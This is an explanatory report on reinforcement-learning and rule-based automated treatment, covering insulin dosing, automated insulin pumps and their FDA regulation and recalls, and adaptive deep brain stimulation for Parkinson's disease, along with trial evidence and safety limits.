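The reward is highest when blood glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL, the usual target in intensive care. A reading of 100, which is normal in a healthy person, scores about the same as 203. As a result, the policy is cautious and recommends less insulin than doctors gave when glucose is below 180. The two differed most at around 140 mg/dL, where doctors gave about 6 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The doctors may have been overtreating these patients, or they may have known something missing from the record, such as a plan to restart feeding.

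Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists, who could see the full day's glucose readings, to choose hourly doses for 20 past patients. GLUCOSE's doses were closer to the endocrinologists' choices than the treating doctors' doses were. The average difference was 0.90 units versus 1.97 in the MIMIC-IV patients and 1.90 versus 2.24 in the others. Like RL-DITR's comparison, this test measured agreement with experts, but it involved no current patients.

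A safety constraint limits GLUCOSE to 10 units of insulin an hour and leaves larger doses to a physician. The limit would still allow 8 units for a patient whose blood glucose is already 90 mg/dL, so it can't replace a check on each dose. Desman and colleagues propose testing the system in shadow mode and then in a prospective trial.

### An exercise programme after prostate surgery

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies RL to a treatment where mistakes do less harm. Many men leak urine after prostate surgery, and pelvic floor exercises can help. The researchers' phone app adjusts these exercises, along with schedules for drinking and urinating.

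If a patient keeps up with the programme but still leaks, the app may add 15 minutes of exercise. If he then stops completing his sessions, it may cut the extra time to 5 minutes. Preset limits prevent abrupt changes, and the app refers uncertain cases to a clinician, as it did for 3 of the 16 men in the pilot study. It also occasionally tries an option other than the one it rates highest, which is easier to justify with exercise than with insulin.

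The reward depends on whether patients complete their exercises and keep using the app, with deductions for abrupt changes and for approaching the safety limits. It doesn't include leakage, because recovery is slow and varies between patients. The policy could therefore receive a high reward for keeping men exercising even if the exercises didn't help.

Over three months, the median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. The pilot had no control group, and 11 of the 16 men had undergone surgery only one to three months earlier, so many might have improved anyway.

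Like the RL-DITR trial, this pilot had 16 patients, so even with no harm observed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 17%. When the harm in question is sore muscles, that uncertainty needn't prevent a larger study with little supervision. Patients can also skip an exercise that feels wrong, but they can't undo an insulin injection.

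## Automated insulin delivery: automatic treatment in daily use

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to replace it every day. Many now wear a system that does much of this automatically. A sensor under the skin, called a continuous glucose monitor, sends a reading about every five minutes to software on a pump or phone. The software calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it through a thin tube called a cannula. Doctors help choose the settings and review the results at clinic visits, but nobody approves individual doses, and the automatic treatment runs unsupervised while the wearer sleeps.

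No marketed insulin delivery system appears to use RL. Engineers designed the dosing formulas, so these pumps provide evidence about automatic treatment but not about learned dosing rules.

### One cycle of the loop

Insulin pumps deliver a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, usually for meals. Control-IQ, software from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, adjusts basal insulin and can add boluses. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* describes its standard rules, which depend on the glucose level the software predicts 30 minutes ahead.

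| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stop basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduce basal insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keep the preset rate |
| Above 160 | Increase basal insulin |
| Above 180 | Also give a correction bolus, at most once an hour |

The algorithm calculates the correction bolus needed to reach 110 mg/dL, but the pump delivers only 60% of it. The full algorithm is proprietary, so the following invented example simplifies the arithmetic.

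At 15:00 a woman's sensor reads 190 mg/dL and her glucose is rising. The software predicts 210 by 15:30. According to her settings, one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, so bringing it down from 210 to 110 would take 100 / 40, or 2.5 units.

Some of that insulin is already in her body. Insulin delivered under the skin works for hours, and Control-IQ assumes five. As *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* explains, the software counts every bolus as well as any basal insulin above or below the preset rate. If 0.8 units from lunch are still active and the pump has recently given 0.2 units of extra basal insulin, the dose is

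$$0.6\times\left(\frac{210-110}{40}-1.0\right)=0.9\text{ units}$$

The pump delivers 0.9 units and adds them to the total for active insulin. At 15:05 a new reading shows that her glucose has hardly changed, because the insulin has only begun to work. Software that ignored active insulin would calculate a dose of 1.5 units. If it could also repeat the dose at every reading, it would give 18 units within an hour, enough in theory to lower her glucose by 720 mg/dL. The allowance for active insulin and the hourly limit both guard against this.

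The 60% rule protects her if the settings are wrong. Suppose that, after a long walk, each unit lowers her glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 40. The 1.9 units now active would take her from 210 to 96, while a full correction would have taken her to 60, which is dangerously low. When the settings are right, the rule leaves her at about 134, and the software has to keep correcting towards its target. An overdose is harder to correct than this shortfall, because the pump can stop giving insulin but can't take any back.

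Control-IQ also intervenes less during sleep, when the wearer is less able to notice a mistake. Its sleep mode targets a narrower glucose range but gives no automatic correction boluses and makes only the smaller basal adjustments.

### Who announces the meals

After a meal, glucose starts to rise before insulin delivered under the skin has had much effect, so a system that waits for the rise responds late. In a hybrid system, the user enters the meal's carbohydrate and takes a bolus for it, while the software controls insulin delivery for the rest of the day. *Closed-loop therapy* classes all the approved systems it covers as hybrid.

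The iLet, another American system, needs less input from the user. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, a review from October 2026, it starts from the user's body weight alone, and the user still has to announce each meal but can describe it roughly instead of counting carbohydrates.

CamAPS HX is a fully automatic system, so it works without announcements. Researchers at Cambridge have tested it in type 2 diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults who needed dialysis, a higher-risk group that the RL-DITR trial excluded. Each spent 20 days on the system and 20 days on conventional insulin treatment, in random order. Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8% of the time with CamAPS HX and 37.7% without it, a difference of about three and a half hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was very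 short in both periods (0.1% and 0.2%).

One participant had an episode of severe hypoglycemia during the CamAPS HX period, while the algorithm wasn't running. The episode counts against the system as a treatment, though not against the algorithm's dosing, because interruptions are part of using the system. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger planned trial comparing CamAPS HX with standard insulin treatment in 244 people over 26 weeks.

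### The control methods inside marketed systems

*Closed-loop therapy* lists three main methods. The oldest is proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which industry has long used to regulate temperature and pressure. If $e$ is the amount by which glucose exceeds its target, the insulin rate is

$$u(t)=K_P\,e(t)+K_I\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau+K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to how high glucose is now, the second to how long it has been high, and the third to how fast it is rising. Engineers tune the three constants. Insulin systems add an allowance for active insulin because the basic formula does not account for it.

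Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient. At each step, the software predicts glucose under many possible series of doses and looks for the series that minimises a cost such as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\hat g_{t+k}-g^*\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\big(u_{t+k}-u_{\text{basal}}\big)^2,\qquad 0\le u_{t+k}\le u_{\max}$$

Here $\hat g$ is predicted glucose, $g^*$ is the target and $u$ is the insulin dose. The constant λ sets the penalty for large departures from the basal rate, and $u_{\max}$ is a fixed upper limit on the dose. The pump gives only the first dose of the best series, and the software repeats the calculation with the next reading. A poor prediction therefore affects one step before new data can correct it.

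Fuzzy logic turns clinicians' rules of thumb, such as "if glucose is high and rising fast, give more", into insulin doses. A reading can count as partly high, so the dose changes gradually instead of jumping at a cut-off.

Like RL, MPC chooses a dose based on its expected later effects. But MPC calculates each decision afresh from an explicit model, while an RL program usually searches in advance and stores the result as a policy. An engineer can check an MPC model's assumptions about insulin and write the maximum dose into the calculation. Both are harder to do with a neural network that has learned a policy.

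Some marketed systems also adapt to the wearer without using RL. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* describes CamAPS FX, an approved system that starts from body weight and total daily insulin, then updates its estimates of how strongly and how long insulin acts in that person. It doesn't try out treatment strategies to find the one with the highest total reward.

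### A simulator in place of animals

Before the first human trial of a closed-loop insulin system, developers can replace the usual animal tests with tests in UVA/Padova, the simulator from the diabetes trial by Frost and colleagues. The FDA has accepted this substitute since 2008. The simulator's full version contains 300 virtual patients, who differ in insulin sensitivity, sugar stores and rate of stomach emptying. A developer connects a controller to these patients, simulates their meals and checks for dangerously high or low blood sugar.

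Tests on a handful of animals could show little about how well a controller works for patients as different as a small child and an insulin-resistant adult. The simulator also lets a developer run the same patient through the same day twice with different doses, which is impossible with animals or people.

The FDA's acceptance covers only the step before human trials. The equations describe glucose and insulin, and a controller that performs well on them may still fail because a cannula tears or a tired user ignores an alarm.

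### RL controllers in virtual patients

Researchers have studied RL insulin pumps mainly in simulators, and much of this work aims at full automation. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a July 2026 review of systems that need no meal announcements, includes two RL designs. Researchers tested one on virtual patients with unannounced meals. The other detects a meal from the glucose readings and then uses a learned policy to choose the bolus.

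Recent designs add safeguards to the policy. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) combines "proactive guidance" with "reactive correction". *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (January 2026) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) simulated 44 days for each virtual adult, 30 to prepare the policy and 14 to test it. The controller chose a dose between 0 and 3 units every three minutes, with a short pause required between doses. Without the pause, doses could total 60 units in an hour, so the 3-unit limit alone would have given little protection. The researchers did not test the controller in patients because wrong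 insulin doses are dangerous.

As with binned records, testing a policy in the simulator it learned from won't reveal the simulator's errors that it has learned to exploit. Real patients may also differ from the virtual ones. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a simulator for studying this mismatch in type 1 and type 2 diabetes. The simulator hides each patient's insulin sensitivity from the policy, and its virtual patients don't always follow the policy's advice.

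Hospital patients have received insulin doses that RL-DITR recommended and a physician confirmed. A neural network has controlled insulin automatically in people, but such a network doesn't necessarily use RL, since it can simply learn to imitate an existing controller. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a September 2026 review, describes a small randomised crossover trial in which patients' glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with an established MPC algorithm. Time below 70 mg/dL was also similar (1.9% and 1.8%). The network needed only a sixth of the computation, which could suit a small pump, but it gave no better control. Because MPC already kept these patients in range for seven-eighths of the day, an RL controller would have little room to improve on it in such a group, and there is more to gain when patients don't announce their meals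 to the system.

### What the pivotal trials measured

The main trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, enrolled 168 people aged 14 to 71 with type 1 diabetes. It randomly assigned two thirds of them to use Control-IQ for six months and the rest to use a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severely low blood sugar, but one person using Control-IQ developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin.

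None of the 112 people in the Control-IQ group had a severe blood sugar low, but the true share who would have one in six months could still be as high as 2.6%.

The iLet's main trial, published in 2022, assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the device and 107 to their usual care, which for some already included an automatic pump. After 13 weeks, time in range was again 11 points higher with the device. Average glucose, measured by a blood test that reflects the previous few months, also improved. But there were 17.7 severe lows per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care (p = 0.39), or roughly ten episodes and three during the trial. That is too few to rule out either that the device halves the rate of severe lows or that it multiplies the rate several times.

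The gain in time in range is much more certain. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* cites meta-analyses in which automatic systems raised time in range by 9% to 12% on average compared with other intensive insulin treatment, with no increase in low glucose. The trials don't show which system is best. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* that no randomised trial has directly compared the marketed hybrid systems.

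Clinicians still influence results through the settings. Among Control-IQ users, stronger settings were associated with more time in range and slightly more low glucose. People who choose strong settings may also manage their diabetes more closely in other ways, so the settings may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a doctor who changes the expected effect of one unit of insulin from 40 to 30 mg/dL raises every later correction dose, in effect approving hundreds of doses in advance.

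### The FDA's category for dosing software

In the United States, a new type of device starts in class III, the highest-risk class, unless the FDA decides otherwise. In December 2019, at Tandem's request, the agency placed Control-IQ in class II and created a category for software like it, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the category to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356.

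"Interoperable" means that the dosing software can work with separately cleared sensors and pumps. A fault can therefore arise in the connections between products from three companies, and many of the category's requirements, known as special controls, cover those connections.

Developers must supply clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic conditions, and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. The label must warn against use in children unless evidence supports that use, and must report how often severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study. The FDA can also require developers to collect data after launch to look for rare harms, which the trials of Control-IQ and the iLet were too small to measure.

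The regulation requires secure pairing and reliable data transmission. The controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits. Developers must also show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns, so in effect they need a tested fallback mode.

The software must record its commands, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. After an episode of severe low blood sugar, investigators need these records to tell whether the sensor misread, the software miscalculated or the pump gave the wrong amount of insulin. They also need them to find out why the patient got a certain dose, since no nurse chose it and could explain it afterwards.

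The regulation doesn't prescribe a control method or a minimum time in range. An RL controller could in principle qualify, but its developers would have to link every identified hazard to a safeguard and show that the safeguard works in the final design. This is easier to do for a dose limit enforced outside the policy than for caution the policy is meant to have learned.

Once the category existed, other companies could seek clearance by comparing their product with one already in it. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm this way in December 2025, less than six months after receiving the application.

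### When the loop breaks

Control-IQ stops adjusting insulin when sensor data have been missing for 20 minutes, and the pump returns to its preset rates. Omnipod 5 switches to a fallback mode after the same interval. According to an FDA clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, this mode gives no more than the preset basal insulin. Both systems fall back on a rate that was acceptable for the wearer before automation, and both fallbacks end when valid readings return.

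In February 2025, Tandem found a fault in how its pump software handles the return of glucose readings after a gap. The software estimates the missing readings to work out whether glucose is rising or falling. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) records that one version did this incorrectly if the reading before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL, and could then give too much or too little insulin. The record covers only 85 pumps. Tandem told users to switch off the automation and rely on the fallback, in which the pump runs at its preset rates.

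A later defect affected far more people. The software in some pumps paired with a newer sensor could give an unexpected correction bolus and cause low glucose, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of the official record. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists 122,958 pumps.

The 20-minute rule helps only when readings stop. Abbott recalled some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors in November 2025 because they gave falsely low readings. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The agency warned that users might eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. It didn't report how many of the people harmed used automatic pumps, but some automated systems use this type of sensor, including the one planned for the 244-person CamAPS HX trial. If such a sensor read 65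 when true glucose was 250, software with rules like Control-IQ's would stop the insulin, as designed. The fallback wouldn't start, because the sensor would still be sending plausible readings.

Pumps can also fail without an immediate alert. In March 2026 Insulet began recalling Omnipod 5 pods, the disposable pumps that stick to the skin, because a tear in the internal tubing let insulin leak inside the pod. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 476 serious injuries and no deaths by April 17. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026), which covers about 1.24 million units, the pod stopped and sounded an alarm if enough insulin leaked to short the electronics. Otherwise, the wearer might get an alert only after glucose had stayed high and the software had reached its limit on automatic doses.

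That limit is meant to prevent overdoses, but here it revealed an underdose, and only after the wearer had gone without enough insulin for some time. Some wearers got no alert. Software that records the leaked insulin as delivered will also overestimate how much insulin is active in the body. In May, Insulet recalled more pods for a tear closer to the skin, where a user might notice wetness or the smell of insulin. FDA's second *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 24 serious injuries and again warns users not to rely on alerts alone.

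Tandem's Mobi pump was recalled in November 2026 because a safeguard could detect a blockage that didn't exist and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). For someone who makes no insulin, a stopped pump becomes dangerous within hours, especially if they sleep through the alarm. Designers therefore can't treat shutting off the pump as a safe default, and have to weigh the risk of missing a real blockage against the harm of interrupting treatment for a false alarm.

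These injury counts can't be used to rank the devices, because the notices don't give the number of people exposed or how long they used the products. The counts do show that much of the danger comes from sensors and tubing, which a better dosing policy wouldn't fix.

### Why insulin came before sepsis

Insulin software aims to keep glucose in range, which is worthwhile in itself, and a sensor shows every five minutes whether it is succeeding. In sepsis, a monitor shows blood pressure continuously, but a better pressure doesn't guarantee survival, so an automatic system could hold the pressure at 65 mmHg all night and still be giving the wrong treatment.

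Feedback on insulin is also fast and repeated. A wearer's sensor gives up to 288 readings a day, so the software can correct its own errors and adapt to one person over weeks. Researchers can test two systems in the same person, as in the dialysis trial. By contrast, a patient usually goes through septic shock once, and the AI Clinician learned from a single reward for survival at 90 days.

Sepsis also has no simulator that regulators accept in place of early safety tests. Researchers can build one from hospital records, but any confounding in the records carries over to the virtual patients. The insulin simulator is based on measured physiology, and developers can check its predictions against sensor readings from people.

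Dose limits offer more protection in diabetes than in septic shock because diabetes has a tolerable default. A pump that loses its sensor can return to the wearer's usual basal rate for a few hours, but a patient in septic shock has no usual vasopressor rate. The right dose may become far too low within an hour, and stopping the drug can be fatal within minutes. An automatic sepsis system would therefore need a nurse or doctor nearby as part of its fallback mode.

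The wearer of an insulin pump can often provide that backup. An adult who feels shaky can eat sugar, and one whose glucose won't fall can change the pod or inject insulin by hand. The wearer also knows about meals or exercise that the software can't detect. A patient with septic shock, however, may be sedated or confused, and depends on staff who are also watching other patients. The pump wearer's backup is weaker during sleep, and it fails if the wearer and the pump rely on the same faulty sensor. The FDA advises users to check with a separate blood glucose meter when readings don't match symptoms, which gives them a measurement that doesn't depend on the pump's sensor.

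## Learned controllers for deep brain stimulation

In Parkinson's disease, neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement, gradually die. Movements become slow and stiff, and many patients develop a tremor. When drugs no longer control these symptoms well enough, surgeons can place electrodes deep in the brain, usually in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus, and connect them to a pulse generator in the chest. The pulses correct much of the abnormal activity in these regions.

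Conventional deep brain stimulation runs at a constant strength, which clinicians find by trial and error. A neurologist in Cleveland Clinic's *Trial* calls this setting "a best guess", because the patient's needs change with medication, sleep and activity. The usual current may be too weak when medication wears off, and too strong when a dose is at its peak, causing slurred speech or dyskinesia (involuntary movement). Unneeded current also drains the battery.

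The electrodes can record brain activity as well as stimulate. In most patients they pick up a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, called beta activity, which tends to rise when symptoms worsen and fall with medication or stimulation. Adaptive stimulation uses this signal to adjust the current automatically.

### A learned policy in four patients

Most adaptive stimulation systems follow fixed rules. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) used RL instead in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, and tested the learned policies on four patients at Duke University Medical Center. The treatment was supervised, but the policies changed the current without anyone approving each change, which is rare for an RL policy in clinical care.

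Every two seconds, a tablet computer received the brain signal from the implant and sent back a new setting. The state was the last ten beta readings, covering 20 seconds. The action, $a$, was a fraction of the patient's usual continuous current, from 0 (off) to 1 (full strength), so the policy could never exceed the strength that clinicians had chosen. The reward at each step was

$$r=\begin{cases}-0.3a & \text{if beta activity is below a threshold}\\ -1-0.3a & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

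When beta activity is low, full current scores −0.3 and half current scores −0.15. Over a single step, halving the current therefore raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of high beta activity by less than 15 percentage points. The reward doesn't include tremor, speech or comfort, so a policy could score well even if the patient's hand shakes.

### Learning from experiments on the patients

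The first training data came from a controller that picked currents at random, above a lower bound that the researchers set for safety and comfort. Because the patient's condition couldn't influence the current, these data avoided the confounding that affects hospital records. Later data came from learned policies whose only input was the recorded beta readings, so no unrecorded information influenced the current there either. A fixed two-second cycle also avoided the timing errors that binning causes.

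Collecting better data required experiments on patients, which the Duke team ran in a formal trial with an FDA investigational device exemption and ethics board approval.

Learning took place offline, between monthly visits. At each visit, the team tested two to four RL policies in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, with continuous stimulation between sessions. Between visits, they used that patient's accumulated data to refine the best policies or train new ones. They also trained a much smaller neural network to imitate each policy, which cut the multiplications per decision from over 120,000 to about 400. The smaller networks would be easier to run on an implant, which has little computing power, although in this study the tablet did the calculations.

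Before a visit, the researchers ranked candidate policies by off-policy evaluation, running them on a model of each patient built from past sessions. The scores included hand speed, the patient's own rating and the tremor a smartwatch recorded. Symptoms therefore affected which policies reached the patient, even though the training reward did not include them.

The policies then ran on the patients, so Gao and colleagues could compare the predictions with real results. Nobody has been able to do this for the AI Clinician. Their method generally ranked policies better than importance sampling did, but the test covered only six policies per patient.

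### Less energy, with uncertain effects on symptoms

RL policies controlled the stimulation for about 15 hours in total across the four patients. They used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous treatment, and the reduction was statistically significant in every patient. Beta activity, hand speed, tremor and patient ratings did not differ significantly in most comparisons.

Gao and colleagues describe the policies as non-inferior to continuous stimulation. But a few short sessions can easily miss a real difference, and unlike the iNCDSS insulin trial, the study set no margin for an acceptable loss. Most measures worsened when the team switched stimulation off, so those measures could detect a complete loss of treatment, though perhaps not a partial one. In two patients, tremor returned within seconds at low current.

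The study also doesn't show that RL was necessary. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a six-patient trial led by Dennis Turner, one of Gao's co-authors. The trial used a proportional–integral controller, which is the PID method used in insulin pumps without the derivative term. This controller also reduced power use, with similar clinical results.

Clinical experts closely supervised every RL session and could return the patient to continuous stimulation, although Gao and colleagues describe no specific rules for stopping. The equipment wasn't ready for home use. With an RL policy running, the battery in either the tablet or the implant drained to 10% in under four hours.

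### The approved system and its limits

Medtronic (2025) announced on February 24 that the FDA had approved its BrainSense adaptive system for Parkinson's disease. The system compares the strength of a brain rhythm, usually beta, with thresholds that a clinician sets for each patient, and doesn't use RL.

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers et al., 2024) describes how clinicians set up the system in its main trial, ADAPT-PD. They tested each patient without medication to find the highest current that controlled symptoms with minimal side effects, and set this as the upper limit. They then tested the patient on medication to find the lowest current that still controlled symptoms, and set this as the lower limit.

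In dual-threshold mode, the current rises when the signal is above the upper threshold, falls when it is below the lower one, and otherwise stays the same. By default, the rise takes 2.5 minutes and the fall takes 5, to match the slow effects of medication. Single-threshold mode moves the current between its limits in a quarter of a second, to interrupt long bursts of beta activity.

Suppose a patient's limits are 2.0 and 3.5 milliamps. As the morning tablet wears off, beta activity rises and the current climbs towards 3.5. After the next tablet, the current drifts back towards 2.0. If the heartbeat or a movement contaminates the signal, the current may be briefly wrong, but it stays between limits the clinician has tested. In earlier studies the current could fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned, so the lower limit now has to be high enough to control symptoms.

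Participants in the trial could also pause the adaptive mode at any time, which restored their established continuous settings as a fallback.

### What the trial measured

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the results of the ADAPT-PD trial. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation, and 45 of them reached the evaluation of one or both adaptive modes. The main measure was "good" time, when symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia. Adaptive stimulation counted as a success if a participant lost less than two hours of good time a day, which was the case for 91% of participants in dual mode and 79% in single mode.

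The trial required only half of the participants to succeed, and the two-hour margin was chosen post hoc. About one in five people in single mode did not meet even that margin.

Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* reports an average gain of 1.3 hours of good time a day in dual mode and 0.6 in single mode. But participants knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and they weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. The company acknowledges that the trial can't establish superiority. After the evaluation, 44 of the 45 remaining participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, but this excludes the 23 who had left earlier.

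During setup and adjustment, nearly a quarter of participants had dyskinesia from the stimulation, and a similar share had worse Parkinson's symptoms. Reprogramming resolved all the stimulation-related problems in this phase except one case of insomnia. No participant had a serious device-related event, but with 44 people the true rate could be as high as 6.6%.

Stimulation energy fell by 13% to 15%, much less than in the Duke sessions. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* cites a pooled analysis of 19 small studies in which the average saving was about 55%. A lower limit on current protects patients from undertreatment but also reduces the possible savings. Battery life improved by 5% in dual mode but worsened by 4% in single mode, perhaps because sensing and rapid adjustment also use power.

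Signal problems have continued in ordinary use. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients on the commercial system. Overall well-being improved and six patients kept the adaptive mode, but electrical artefacts sometimes made the device adapt wrongly.

### Why direct action was acceptable

| | RL policies at Duke | Approved system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of current | Neural network trained for each patient | Thresholds set by a clinician |
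| Permitted range | 0% to 100% of the usual current | Between two tested limits |
| Setting | Clinic sessions of 5 to 20 minutes | Daily life |
| Who could stop it | Supervising experts | The patient |
| Default | Continuous stimulation | Continuous stimulation |

In both cases, a wrong setting usually has visible effects that fade soon after someone corrects it. The Duke team could switch stimulation off for comparison, usually for only five minutes to limit discomfort. The patients also had a continuous stimulation setting that had already worked for them, so they could return to it if a new one failed.

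Supervision and limits on current can partly replace each other. The Duke policies could reduce the current to zero because experts were in the room. The approved system normally can't do this, but it can work without an expert present because clinicians have checked the lowest and highest currents it can deliver.

Harm from a change in current can persist after the change is undone. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can trigger a seizure, and that safe limits differ between patients. A ten-second tremor may be harmless when a patient is sitting in a clinic but not when they are on a staircase. Short sessions also can't reveal harms that take days to appear.

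### Newer work on RL and brain stimulation

RL has since been used to choose brain stimulation for people without an implant. In *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026) delivered magnetic pulses from outside the skull to 25 healthy volunteers. The researchers fixed the strength of the pulses, and the algorithm chose which of eight phases of a brain rhythm to target. Its reward depended on how strongly a hand muscle twitched. The algorithm learned over 400 trials during the session. This was acceptable because a poor choice only produced a twitch of the wrong size.

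When the goal was a stronger response, twitches were larger immediately after training at the phase the algorithm had learned, but when the goal was a weaker response, they didn't fall significantly. Thirty minutes later, responses had increased in both conditions. The effects of brain stimulation can therefore outlast the pulses, so researchers have to test whether they are reversible. For every volunteer who repeated a condition, the algorithm learned a different phase the second time, so a policy learned in one session may not suit the next.

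Research on RL for implants is still mostly done in simulation. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 239 studies published up to 2025. Sixteen used RL alone, and none of the systems reviewed had reached routine clinical use. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease* (Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) lists the remaining obstacles as the large amount of data RL needs, unstable exploration and the limited hardware of implants.

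*In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) describes a controller trained on a "brain-on-chip" model and raises the possibility of continuing to train it in live patients. With continued training, the policy running on Friday would differ from the one a clinician tested on Monday. Fixed limits on the current would still apply, but the evidence for the policy's choices within those limits would be out of date.

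The latest adaptive stimulation tested in patients doesn't appear to use reinforcement learning. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* describes a feasibility trial in five people. Krigel (2026) reports in *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson's Patients' Every Step* that the implant detects brain signals linked to each step and adjusts stimulation within fractions of a second.

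### Drugs that cannot be withdrawn

Each new setting of a stimulator's current replaces the previous one, while doses of a drug add up. If a fault makes a stimulator deliver too much current for an hour, the excess stops as soon as someone corrects the setting. If an insulin pump made the same error, most of the extra insulin would still be active after someone corrected the pump.

A limit on each drug dose protects patients less than a limit on stimulation current, because earlier doses may still be active in the body. The limit also has to cover that remaining amount, as it does in Control-IQ's calculation. Supervision has to last longer too. Twenty minutes is enough to see tremor return, but the full effect of a change in warfarin dose may take days to appear. Random exploration across a wide range gave the Duke team its cleanest data, but it would be much harder to justify with drug doses.

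Norepinephrine and fluid, the two main treatments for septic shock, differ in how easily they can be reversed. A device could quickly undo a small increase in norepinephrine, which wears off within minutes, but it couldn't remove a litre of fluid already given. An automatic system could adjust norepinephrine within narrow limits and leave each large fluid dose to a clinician. But it would still lack the tested default setting that made stimulation safer to automate.

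## Device law in the United States and Europe

A company could sell the AI Clinician's sepsis dosing rule as software that shows each dose to a doctor, or as software that sends it straight to an infusion pump. US law exempts some advisory software from medical device regulation, but not software that treats patients by itself. European law has no equivalent exemption, and both versions would probably fall into its highest risk class. Neither legal system has separate rules for RL. Regulation depends more on the software's purpose and the harm it could do than on how its developers arrived at the doses.

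### Four tests for decision-support software

Congress created the US exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software is exempt only if it passes all four of these tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
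2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these tests. The guidance is dated January 29 and replaced a version issued on January 6. It isn't binding, but it shows developers which products the agency expects to regulate.

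Under the first test, a "pattern" means repeated measurements. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Vital signs taken at separate clinical visits generally aren't a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns, and doesn't specify how many readings make a pattern.

The third test changed most in 2026. Software still fails it by giving a specific treatment output or directive. The 2022 guidance also treated software as a device if it offered one selected solution instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the revised guidance drops this wording. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, but it doesn't define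 "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulation.

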